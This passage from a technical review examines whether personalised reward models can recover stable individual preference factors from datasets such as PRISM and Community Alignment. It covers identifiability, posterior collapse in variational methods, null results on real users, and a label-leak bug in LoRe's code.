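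Schwartz's circle avoids part of this problem because its main finding is the order of the values, which stays the same however we turn the circle. But it does not supply a unique list of values either, since Schwartz and colleagues divided it into 19 values instead of ten in 2012.

Two analyses that use the same rule for choosing axes can agree on the wrong ones. The four groups of people had separate tastes for brevity and warmth, but varimax selected the sum and the difference of those tastes as its axes. If researchers gave those people a questionnaire about the two qualities and applied varimax to the answers, they would get the sum and the difference again. The learned factors would match the questionnaire factors perfectly, even though neither set would separate brevity from warmth.

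A match still shows that a difference found in people's choices between chatbot answers also appears when researchers measure the same people in another way. This is evidence about the space in which people differ, but any particular division of that space into axes needs further support.

### What PRISM and Community Alignment record

Few preference datasets contain enough information about each person to attempt such a comparison. Two of the most detailed are PRISM and Community Alignment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected PRISM online in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), and Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in 2025.

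| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Prompts | Participants' own | Participants' own, plus a fixed set |
| First answers to each prompt | Up to four, from different models out of a pool of 21 | Four from one model: a default answer and three written together to reflect diverse values |
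| Later answers | Two from the participant's favourite model | Four written together to reflect diverse values |
| What people did | Rated each answer on a sliding scale | Chose the best of four |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | 2,582 |
| Information about people | Demographics, use of AI, ratings of how much various qualities matter, and written descriptions of their values and of ideal AI behaviour | Age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, plus written reasons for 44% of choices |

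Neither dataset includes scores on the World Values Survey, Schwartz's questionnaire or a Big Five test, so an analyst would have to question people again to use them. The nearest substitute is PRISM's ratings of how important different qualities are in an answer, but most of these ratings vary little. Nearly everyone considers it important that answers are factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. People disagree only about more subjective qualities, such as matching the user's values, which averages 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

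The samples also limit what each dataset can show. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset on values, counts only nine PRISM respondents from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. Community Alignment has hundreds of people in each of its five countries, but all of them had to know some English, and about three quarters or more in every country had a post-secondary degree.

In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, which makes it hard to separate what they like from what they ask about. Community Alignment reduces this problem by using shared prompts. But its default answers were generated with an instruction to keep them short, and the other answers were not. If a learned factor separates people who pick the default from people who don't, it could reflect preferences about length as easily as values.

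### Do people vary more than models?

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people differ along the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions when they choose between chatbot answers. They surveyed 15,000 people and showed each one 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Each prompt came with a default answer and three the researchers had chosen by hand, usually one for each end of a value dimension and one in between. Choosing the traditional answer scored 0, the balanced one 0.5 and the secular one 1, and a person's average score was their position on that dimension. The researchers scored survival and self-expression in the same way.

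People in every country spread widely around the balanced midpoint. In English, almost all of the 21 language models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

Part of the spread among people is probably noise. The main analysis left out every prompt where a participant chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a typical American's position on each averages about three choices. If people had no preferences on these dimensions and chose at random among the three remaining answers, their averages would still centre on the midpoint, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' positions average over many more prompts, so they would scatter less in any case. Leaving out the default answers,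 which mostly leaned towards self-expression, also widens the gap between people and models. When the researchers put them back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the five countries had very similar distributions. They suggest that everyday prompts don't elicit the national differences that appear when surveys ask about religion or abortion. This similarity weakens the case for using country as an auxiliary variable, because country can help identify the factors only if their distribution differs between countries. It also shows that dimensions derived from differences between countries may not distinguish countries in a new setting.

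### Qualities on which the answers do not differ

The weighted-sum model shows why choices can't reveal a taste for a quality on which the answers don't differ:

log-odds of choosing A over B = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each w is the person's weight on a quality and each d is the difference between the two answers on that quality. If the answers in every pair are equally traditional, that d is always zero. The person's weight on tradition could then be 5 or −5 without changing any probability, and no method can recover it.

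Small differences between the answers are nearly as bad. One comparison gives p(1 − p)d² of information about a weight, where p is the probability of choosing A and d is how much the two answers differ on the attribute being weighted. If the answers differ a tenth as much, an analyst needs about a hundred times as many comparisons for the same precision.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial preferences. They used GPT-4o as a judge that always preferred the answer closest to one value, such as tradition, and chose arbitrarily when answers tied. They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's choices with DPO, and measured how often its answers beat the original model's according to the same judge. Only the source of the candidate answers varied:

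| Value that the judge preferred | Four separate answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Answers that one model wrote together to be diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

A result of 50% means training achieved nothing. The judge's preferences were far more consistent than a person's, but the usual ways of generating answers often left little for the model to learn. Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers.

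PRISM has a similar gap for brevity. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues told the models to keep every answer to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not distort people's ratings. This was sensible for comparing models, but nobody can tell from the ratings whether a person prefers answers of 50 words or 500. If a brevity factor appears in Community Alignment but not in PRISM, the difference may come from the answers people rated rather than from the people themselves.

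### Asking the same person again

People do not always make the same choice twice, even with varied answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged them again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

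This limits how well any model could predict their choices. As in the analysis by Saravanan and colleagues, let m be a person's probability of picking one answer minus their probability of picking the other, so that two independent choices agree with probability (1 + m²)/2. An agreement rate of 68% means that the average of m² is 0.36, so the average of |m| lies between 0.36 and 0.6. A perfect model would always predict the more likely choice and be right (1 + |m|)/2 of the time, which averages only 68% to 80%.

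These figures are rough. They come from only ten people, and participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a disagreement. But the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, and people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

Judgements about what answers are like seem steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then re-rated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale. The two experiments used different measures, but their results suggest that response factors may be easier to measure reliably than user factors.

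*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Nobody has a deep preference about such a greeting, so these ratings are probably weak evidence of that person's values.

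Inconsistency can also resemble a preference. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. A model could learn a factor from this difference that looks like "tolerance of harm" but partly measures carelessness. The link may be partly an artifact of the rating scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

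General preferences appear to last longer than individual ratings suggest. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them their own earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But people may agree with a reasonable statement without having held that view throughout, and 47% edited the text when they had the chance.

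The same people were less consistent when the researchers measured a current preference in two ways. After talking to four models, participants rated and ranked them, and the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 69% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. An analyst should therefore expect a factor to agree less with behaviour than with ratings.

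### How much demographics explain

Age, gender and country are the easiest outside measures to obtain, but they account for little of the difference between individuals. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) examined eight datasets of safety or offensiveness ratings. They estimated the variance between raters after accounting for differences between items, then measured how much it fell when they added information about the raters. Adding demographics reduced it by about 5% on average, and by 2.7% in PRISM. Adding cultural zones, which group countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, also reduced it by about 5% on average, and by 1.4% in PRISM.

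Some items divide people by culture more than these averages show. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that on roughly one item in ten, people from only one quarter of the cultural map would probably call the content unsafe. With a stricter threshold, the share falls to about 3%. Culture can therefore strongly affect how people rate a particular item, such as an insult to the Catholic Church, and still be a poor predictor of how a given person will rate most content.

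*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by training language models to predict individual annotators' judgements of texts. The models learned from an annotator's past judgements, but they learned no demographic patterns that carried over to new annotators. Once a model had an identifier for each annotator, adding demographics did not improve its predictions.

If demographics explain 5% of the variance between people, even a factor that measured people's positions perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.22 (√0.05) with the best demographic prediction of those positions. A weak correlation with age or country is therefore no evidence against a factor, and one that correlates strongly with them probably misses most of the differences between individuals.

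### Five checks for a proposed factor

Suppose a model finds a factor that an analyst wants to call a taste for brevity. The analyst can test that label with five checks, starting with the easiest.

1. *Repeat reliability.* Estimate each user's score from two separate sets of comparisons, preferably weeks apart, and correlate the two scores. More comparisons make scores more reliable: if one set gives a reliability of r, a set k times as large should give kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A reliability of 0.4 from PRISM's median of 19 comparisons would become about 0.7 with Community Alignment's 67. Passing shows that the factor captures a lasting difference between users. That difference could still be a habit, such as picking whichever answer comes first, unless the order is random. It could also be a difference in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful"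 as "informative" will look perfectly consistent beside someone who reads it as "supportive".

2. *Agreement across seeds and datasets.* Refit the model from new random starting points, then on a dataset with different people, prompts and answers. If the datasets share no users, apply both versions of the factor to the same new pairs of answers and correlate the results. Passing shows that the factor doesn't depend on a lucky start or on one collection of data. It does not rule out a bias that both datasets share.

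3. *Prediction of new choices.* Remove the factor, refit the model, and see how much worse it predicts choices that it did not train on. The loss should be larger than the loss from removing a factor with users' scores shuffled. Passing shows that the factor carries information about individual users. It does not show that the axis is right, because a mixture of brevity and warmth would also help predict choices.

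4. *Correlation with a separate measure.* Ask users directly how much they value short answers, and compare their replies with the factor. Measurement error weakens the correlation. If the factor has a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.7, even a perfect match would give a correlation of only √(0.5 × 0.7), or 0.59. It therefore helps to ask about warmth too. If the two tastes are uncorrelated, a true brevity factor should be related to the brevity questions and unrelated to the warmth questions, whereas an equal mixture would be related to both. Passing shows that the factor reflects something users can report outside the comparisons. Failing is harder to interpret, because in PRISM people's stated priorities had only weak correlations with the reasons they later gave for their choices.

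5. *Response to a controlled change.* Rewrite answers so that only their length changes, and show users both versions in random order. Users with high scores should choose the short version more often than users with low scores. Then change only the warmth. If the two tastes are uncorrelated, the factor should not predict who prefers the warmer version. Passing both parts shows that the factor measures a taste for brevity rather than a mixture of the two. An analyst could confirm a combined taste in the same way, by making answers shorter and warmer together, so this check establishes what a factor measures but not that people's tastes naturally divide along that line.

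## Do variational models recover types of user?

A model can sort people into types without finding the axes along which they differ. Suppose it places Ana and Ben close together, and Chloe and Dev close together elsewhere. Rotating the axes changes everyone's coordinates but leaves both groups intact. Types are therefore easier to recover than individual traits. In 2024, a method based on the variational autoencoder seemed to have found them in simulated preference data.

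### How Variational Preference Learning works

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a latent vector z, a list of numbers inferred from that user's choices. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the method needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. It works in four steps:

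1. A language model turns each of the user's comparisons into two embeddings, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response.
2. An encoder network combines up to eight of these comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z. Together they define a normal distribution over the positions the user might occupy.
3. The method draws one z from that distribution.
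4. A reward model takes this z together with the embedding of a new response and outputs a score.

The Bradley–Terry model again turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

average log p(choice | responses, z) − β × KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when z helps the reward model predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty with strength β. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed prior p, usually a standard normal distribution. This discourages the encoder from giving every user a precise but arbitrary position.

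### The original clusters

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on artificial users. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They created one type of user for each quality. A user of the honesty type, for example, always chooses the answer with the higher honesty score. One version of the data had only the helpfulness and honesty types, and another had all four.

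With GPT-2 as the language model, the method predicted 74.8% of choices in the two-type data, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. A two-dimensional plot of the latent vectors showed the two types as separate clusters. When Poddar and colleagues made the answers given to the encoder uninformative by flipping half of them, accuracy fell to that of a single reward model, which shows that the method was using people's answers.

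The two-type test was easier than it sounds because the researchers removed every pair of answers on which the types agreed or were undecided. The types disagree on every remaining pair, so the encoder had to recover only one yes-or-no fact about each user. Its comparisons also came from a fixed set of 100 pairs, or 16 for a larger language model. The encoder could therefore memorize which answers in this small set went with which type, without learning anything general about honesty.

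### When the reward model ignores the vector

Posterior collapse is a training failure in which a model ignores its latent variable. The encoder then outputs the same distribution for everyone, and the personalised model becomes a single reward model with some unused parts. (Kalra and colleagues use the term for a different failure, in which the encoder's output stopped being a valid number.)

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that exact collapse occurs if and only if the probability of the data does not depend on z. The proof takes one line of Bayes' rule:

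p(z | choices) ∝ p(z) × p(choices | z)

The distribution of z stays equal to the prior if and only if the last factor is the same for every z. In that case, the choices provide no information about z.

A collapsed model can fit the data as well as the true one. Wang and colleagues fit a flexible two-component model to 5,000 points drawn from two well-separated clusters. In one best-fitting solution, each component matches one cluster. In another, both components cover all the data, so it makes no difference which component a point belongs to. The two solutions assign the same probability to the data.

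Similarly, when preferences are anonymous and opposite tastes cancel, a reward model that scores all answers equally matches every choice share without using z. A large network can also memorise its training data if each pair of answers has a label from only one user. But a model that uses z can fit better when the data link several choices to each user and users disagree about the same answers.

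Whether training finds that better model depends partly on the penalty. Suppose half of users like short answers and half like long ones, and each follows this taste 88% of the time. Without z, the best prediction is 50%, with an average log-probability of −0.69. If z reveals the type, the average rises to −0.37, a gain of about 0.33. But encoding which of two equally common types a user belongs to adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the penalty. The objective weighs the log-probability of one average comparison against one penalty, so with β = 1, encoding the type in z makes the objective worse.

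In practice researchers make β tiny. Poddar and colleagues set it to zero for the UltraFeedback experiments, removing the penalty. With β at three millionths, revealing the type in this example would add a penalty of about 0.000002, which is too small to outweigh the gain. A more likely cause of collapse is the order in which the networks learn. At first the encoder's output is mostly noise, and the reward model predicts best by ignoring it. The encoder then gets no useful feedback from the predictions, and even a very weak penalty can pull its output towards the prior.

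A strong reward model makes this more likely because it can predict many choices from the text of the answers alone. *CoPL* (2025) tested the 2024 method on two-type UltraFeedback data that kept the pairs on which the types agree. The method was right on 72.7% of the pairs where the types agree and 50.3%, about chance, of the pairs where they disagree. A single reward model scored 74.5% and 49.9%. An oracle that knew the users' types reached only 64.5% overall, compared with 61.8% for the single model, so using z offered little gain in training.

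### Collapse and rotation

Rotating the latent vector z leaves it useful but makes its axes arbitrary. One model's z might hold a user's tastes for brevity and warmth, while another's holds the sum and difference of those tastes. Different values of z lead to different choices in both models, so neither has collapsed.

Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. To avoid collapse, the latent variable has to affect the probability of the data in the fitted model. Identifying the whole model is a stronger requirement because it means ruling out other models that fit equally well. They also design autoencoders in which different latent values always produce different distributions of data. These autoencoders can't collapse, but rotating their latent space preserves this property, so the property can't be used to find the true axes.

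We can detect collapse by replacing a user's vector with a random draw from the prior and checking whether the predictions get worse. But no test of predictions can detect a rotation of the user vectors. The impossibility result for disentangled representations therefore still applies to a variational preference model that has avoided collapse, if its reward model is flexible and the analyst knows nothing else about the users.

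The encoder in Variational Preference Learning slightly favours some axes. It gives each coordinate its own variance but allows no correlations between them, so it can't represent every rotated distribution exactly. This restriction is there to simplify the calculation and is unrelated to how people's tastes divide.

### Four types and no active dimensions

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, were the first to report posterior collapse in preference models. They compared Variational Preference Learning with a single reward model and with their own method, using two sizes of the language model Llama 3. They counted a dimension of z as active if the variance of the encoder's mean for it across users was above 0.005.

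The simplest dataset, Pets, has two types of artificial user who compare sentences about animals. Both types like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The other two datasets use the UltraFeedback types. These are average results over three random seeds, with β at three millionths:

| Data | Llama size | Single reward model | Variational Preference Learning | Swap-guided method | Active dimensions, older and newer method |
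|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 2 types | 3 billion | 57.48% | 99.67% | 100% | Not given |
| Pets, 2 types | 8 billion | 60.74% | 75.33% | 100% | Not given |
| UltraFeedback, 2 types | 3 billion | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% | 88% and 93% |
| UltraFeedback, 2 types | 8 billion | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% | 91% and 97% |
| UltraFeedback, 4 types | 3 billion | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% | 0% and 82% |
| UltraFeedback, 4 types | 8 billion | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% | 0% and 96% |

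On the four-type data, the older method had no active dimensions with either language model at any of the three values of β that Kim and Kim tried. Its predictions were no better than those of a single reward model, while the new method gained almost five points. That gain shows that the users' comparisons contained usable information about their tastes, so the older method's collapse was a failure of training.

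The pattern across β also suggests that a strong penalty was not the cause. On the two-type data, none of the older method's dimensions were active at the *smallest* β, but about 90% were at the middle one. Kim and Kim did not try β = 0, the setting that Poddar and colleagues used for this kind of data. Kim and Kim's data also differ from the original data. A single reward model could score only about 50% if the two types always disagreed, but it scored 62%, which implies that the data still included many pairs on which the types agree. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The older method separated types when the data contained only disagreements, and struggled when the reward model could improve more easily by fitting the pairs on which the types agree.

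### The swap test and the mirrored encoder

Kim and Kim examined how a working encoder differs from a collapsed one. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons and gave the result to the encoder as if it came from a second user with opposite tastes. On Pets with the smaller Llama, where the older method worked, the means for the two users had opposite signs and the variances were the same. With the larger Llama, which they describe as collapsed, both the means and the variances were the same for the two users. The collapse was probably incomplete in some runs, since the older method's 75% accuracy there is well above the single model's 61%.

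Their method trains the encoder to produce this mirror image, by adding a penalty:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the encoder's means and log-variances for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the invented opposite, and η balances the two parts. The first part is zero when the means point in exactly opposite directions, and the second is zero when the log-variances point in the same direction.

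The method makes two further changes. First, it uses a "flow", a chain of invertible transformations, to turn the encoder's normal distribution into a more complicated shape. The flow also uses the swapped comparisons to separate information that reverses under the swap from information that stays the same. Second, z rescales and shifts the embedding of a response instead of being attached to it.

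The flow accounts for most of the improvement. On the four-type data with the larger Llama, the mirror penalty alone left accuracy at 57.18% and every dimension inactive. The flow alone reached 59.10%, and adding the mirror penalty raised this to 62.14%. But when the flow was combined with the new use of z, adding the penalty raised accuracy only from 62.08% to 62.21%. The penalty mattered more with the smaller Llama, where removing it from the full method lowered accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%.

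Mirroring requires a user and their opposite to lie on opposite sides of zero. This inductive bias suits the weighted-sum model, where users with opposite weights have opposite choice probabilities. It prevents the encoder from placing everyone at the same nonzero point, and it fixes where the centre of the space is.

Mirroring does not fix the axes. Eva's opposite has weights of −3 and −1 on brevity and warmth, or −2 and −1 on their sum and difference. Both descriptions have perfect mirror symmetry, and any linear transformation of them would too. Even cubing every coordinate would preserve the symmetry. The penalty also leaves the sign of each axis open, so either end could mean "likes brevity".

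The assumption behind the penalty can also be false. Someone who wants answers of about 150 words has no sensible opposite in an ideal-point model, because reversing their choices favours both 50-word and 500-word answers. In the four-type data, the opposite of an honesty user always picks the less honest answer and belongs to none of the four types. The method does not require the reward model to predict the choices of these invented users. It also applies the penalty before the flow, so the vector that the reward model receives may not be mirrored.

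### What active dimensions and clusters can show

The counts of active dimensions are evidence against reading each coordinate as a trait. In the new method's best run on the two-type data, 97% of the latent vector's 1,024 coordinates were active, or about 990. But one dimension is enough to separate two types, and three are enough to separate four. The active coordinates must therefore repeat the same information, mix it, or reflect something else, such as which comparisons a user happened to answer. A rotation alone could spread one informative direction across all 1,024 coordinates.

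An active dimension may not improve prediction. On the two-type data with the larger Llama, 91% of the older method's dimensions were active, yet its accuracy was only 0.07 points above that of a single reward model. When Kim and Kim gave the older method two to four comparisons per user on the four-type data, 31% of its dimensions became active, but accuracy again did not improve.

Clusters are better evidence, because a rotation can't create or destroy them. But a cluster plot can't confirm any axes, because the plotting methods in these papers, t-SNE and UMAP, start from the distances between points, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Kim and Kim's plots show clearer separation for their method than for the older one, though they judge this by eye. Reporting how often a user's cluster matches the planted type would be a firmer test.

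The planted types are also much simpler than people. Each artificial user follows one GPT-4 score and ignores everything else, and the encoder again drew its comparisons from a survey of 16 pairs. The encoder's success shows that it can identify which of a few fixed rules produced a set of choices. If real tastes vary continuously, there may be no clusters, and a model that sorts people into clusters could be dividing them at arbitrary points.

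### Variational reward factorisation

A 2026 method combines a variational encoder with the shared scoring functions of low-rank reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* calls it VRF. It represents each user as a normal distribution in a latent space, and places K "preference bases" in the same space, each with its own distribution and its own scoring function. A user's weight on a scoring function depends on how close the user's distribution is to that basis:

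weight on basis k ∝ exp(−W²(user, basis k) / τ)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which here combines the difference in means with the difference in spreads. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest bases. The method also moves its prediction closer to 50% if the bases disagree about a pair of answers and the user's weight is spread among them.

Two features help keep VRF's latent space informative. The prior is a mixture of the bases' distributions instead of a single normal distribution, so users can lie near different bases without a large penalty, and a separate term pushes the bases apart. The researchers tested VRF on artificial users who each followed a random mixture of ten existing reward models. In the most varied population, where almost every user followed just one of the ten, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary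 reward model and 86.6% for Variational Preference Learning. Replacing the mixture prior with a standard normal one, or removing the term that separates the bases, reduced VRF's accuracy to 91.7%.

In the same work, Variational Preference Learning also scored below an ordinary reward model on two datasets of real people's choices. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, although the ordinary model in their tests had more training data.

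VRF's bases could correspond to types of user, but its training does not ensure this. The separation term keeps the bases apart in the latent space, but their scoring functions could still be nearly identical. VRF also does not solve the corner problem from LoRe, because the formula above gives every user some weight on every basis, so no user sits exactly at a corner.

A mixture prior brings the model closer to the one Kivva and colleagues studied, but their identifiability proof does not cover binary choices or this way of computing weights.

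The distribution around each user can also give a false impression of certainty about the bases. VRF combines the information from separate comparisons by adding their precisions:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

The user's spread σ therefore shrinks with every comparison, even if the comparisons conflict. It describes how precisely the model has placed the user in its own space. With enough comparisons, σ would approach zero in a rotated space too, so a small σ is not evidence that the axes or the bases are real.

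The researchers named the bases after training. For each basis, they took ten comparisons from the five nearest users in PRISM and asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 what drove those users' preferences. The answers included "conversational & natural" and "empathetic & principled". The prompt told the model that the users had similar preferences, so it would probably have produced a plausible label for any ten comparisons. Comparing these names with labels for randomly chosen groups of users would show how informative they are.

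The artificial users made a more direct test possible, because the researchers knew each user's true weights on the ten reward models. But the researchers measured only how well VRF predicted choices. VRF performed best with eight bases, so those bases could not have matched the ten reward models one to one.

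## Do learned user differences predict real people's choices?

The artificial users in most of these tests differed because researchers designed them to. With real people, nobody knows in advance whether a dataset contains stable individual differences or how large they are. Two studies from 2026 looked for such differences in Community Alignment and seem to disagree. Eldagla and colleagues found that knowing whose choices they were predicting did not change accuracy, while Movva and colleagues found that it helped slightly.

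### Whose direction predicts Ana's choices?

Reward Basis Decomposition is the method, described earlier, that splits each user's weights into a population average w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u. If the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers differ by Δ, training maximises

average log σ(Δ · V(w̄ + δ_u)) − λ₁‖Vw̄‖² − λ₂ × average ‖Vδ_u‖²

The first term rises as the model assigns higher probability to the actual choices. The other two terms are penalties that keep both parts small. With a larger λ₂, it takes more evidence for the model to treat someone as unusual.

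After training, the researchers can set every δ_u to zero and predict everyone's choices from the population average alone. Any loss of accuracy measures how much the user terms contributed.

They also fit a separate direction to each user and predict that user's remaining choices in three ways. For Ana, they would use her own direction, the direction of a randomly chosen other user, and a global direction fitted to everybody. The global direction is fitted to far more data than hers, so it could predict her choices better even if her tastes were unusual. Another user's direction is a fairer comparison because it is about as noisy as Ana's and reflects the same shared preferences. If Ana's own direction predicts her choices better than the other user's does, it must reflect something particular to her. That could be her taste, or the topics she asks about if these recur in the test data.

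### Planted differences

For the first test, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, who each liked a few of ten qualities and disliked a few others. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 answers to 60 prompts, covering the high and low end of each quality. All the users judged answers from this same pool, so a model could not succeed by recognising which user an answer was written for. The researchers also held out whole prompts, so no test answer appeared in training.

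In 37% of the distinct pairs, users disagreed about which answer was better. These are the accuracies on one split of the data:

| Direction used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 48.0% |
| One direction for everyone | 52.2% |
| Another user's direction | 57.7% |
| The user's own direction | 91.1% |
| The true planted direction | 100% |

Averaged over four random seeds, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points (0.40 in accuracy).

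The method still matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction. Two users with similar tastes make the same choice on most pairs, so a direction between theirs can predict both users well.

The artificial users supplied 240 comparisons each, many more than most people in PRISM. The second test therefore used real PRISM embeddings and 15 comparisons per user. The researchers chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. The method matched 99% of users to the correct group. A user's own direction was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for a global direction.

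Even here, good predictions did not guarantee that the model had found the planted direction. When the researchers made the signal eight times stronger, accuracy stayed at 0.83, but the measured alignment between the learned subspace and that direction fell from 0.67 to 0.10.

### No gain on real choices

Eldagla and colleagues used English-language Community Alignment data from 200 users, with a median of 225 pairs per user. Adding the user terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, so the three-point gain over an off-the-shelf reward model, mentioned earlier, came entirely from the population average.

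The penalty on personal deviations does not explain this result, since removing it gave a change of −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 pairs also produced no gain. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own direction predicted their choices about as well as another user's direction did.

The researchers then fitted the shared functions to 140 users and tried to adapt the model to 60 new ones:

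| Pairs from each new user | Population average alone | After adapting to the user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The population average predicted the choices of people outside its training data about three points better than the off-the-shelf model did. Adapting it to these people never improved its predictions, and with only five or ten pairs the model seems to have fitted noise.

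### How strong was the planted signal?

The planted test on PRISM makes it less likely that this null result arose because the method can't detect individual differences. In that test, the method detected planted opposite tastes using real embeddings and as few comparisons per person as the dataset provides. If PRISM users had differed that strongly along one direction, the method should have found it.

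But the planted difference was very large. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so two real answers typically differ along a random direction by about 1/64 of the distance between them (√4096 = 64). The weaker of the two planted signals was half the median distance between answers, or about 32 times that typical difference. Recovering a signal this large shows little about whether the method would detect a mild preference for shorter paragraphs.

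The planted preferences also had the form the model assumes, a straight line in the embedding. Real preferences may depend on the prompt or have an ideal point, such as answers of about 150 words. They may also concern qualities the embedding barely represents, because the embedding came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

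### A reward model that detected brackets

The original LoRe paper, by Bose and colleagues, reports 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, both for users in the training data and for new ones, compared with 62.5% overall for one shared Bradley–Terry model. The result was striking because each user supplied fewer than four training examples on average. However, Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in LoRe's released code while comparing their own method with it.

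The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list containing text. The chat template then printed the rejected answers with the brackets and quotation marks of a Python list. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by its lack of brackets. With this fault, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98. When the researchers formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model. Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published figures.

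A second error was that, during training, the code pulled LoRe's shared functions towards a column from an unrelated internal layer instead of the original reward model's scoring direction. With both errors corrected, LoRe scored about three points below the off-the-shelf model on Community Alignment. It was right on 99.5% of its training pairs but 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat LoRe's original tests on simulated users or on summaries of Reddit posts.

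Holding out data could not expose the formatting fault, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets. Testing on new users could not expose it either. Three other checks could have:

- *Compare accuracy with people's own consistency.* The small repeat experiment described earlier implied that even a perfect model would predict people's choices only 68% to 80% of the time. An accuracy of 98% should have prompted a search for a leak.
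- *Randomise the choices before any processing.* If we decide by coin toss which answer counts as chosen and then run the whole pipeline, accuracy should fall to 50%. With the formatting fault, it would have stayed near 98%. Randomising later would miss the problem. Eldagla and colleagues flipped labels at random as a check on their own method, but if we reverse the difference between two finished embeddings, we reverse the bracket signal too.
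- *Swap users' weights.* A preference for answers without brackets predicts everyone's choices equally well. High accuracy that survives giving Ana's weights to Ben is no evidence of personalisation.

### Concept names depend on who wrote the examples

Eldagla and colleagues also tried to name the shared preference. For each of eleven concepts, such as confidence or fluency, they had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in that concept. They took the average difference between the paired answers' embeddings as the concept's direction and compared it with the population's direction. The largest cosine similarity was 0.08, for confidence, which is small but above the roughly 0.03 that random directions in this space rarely exceed.

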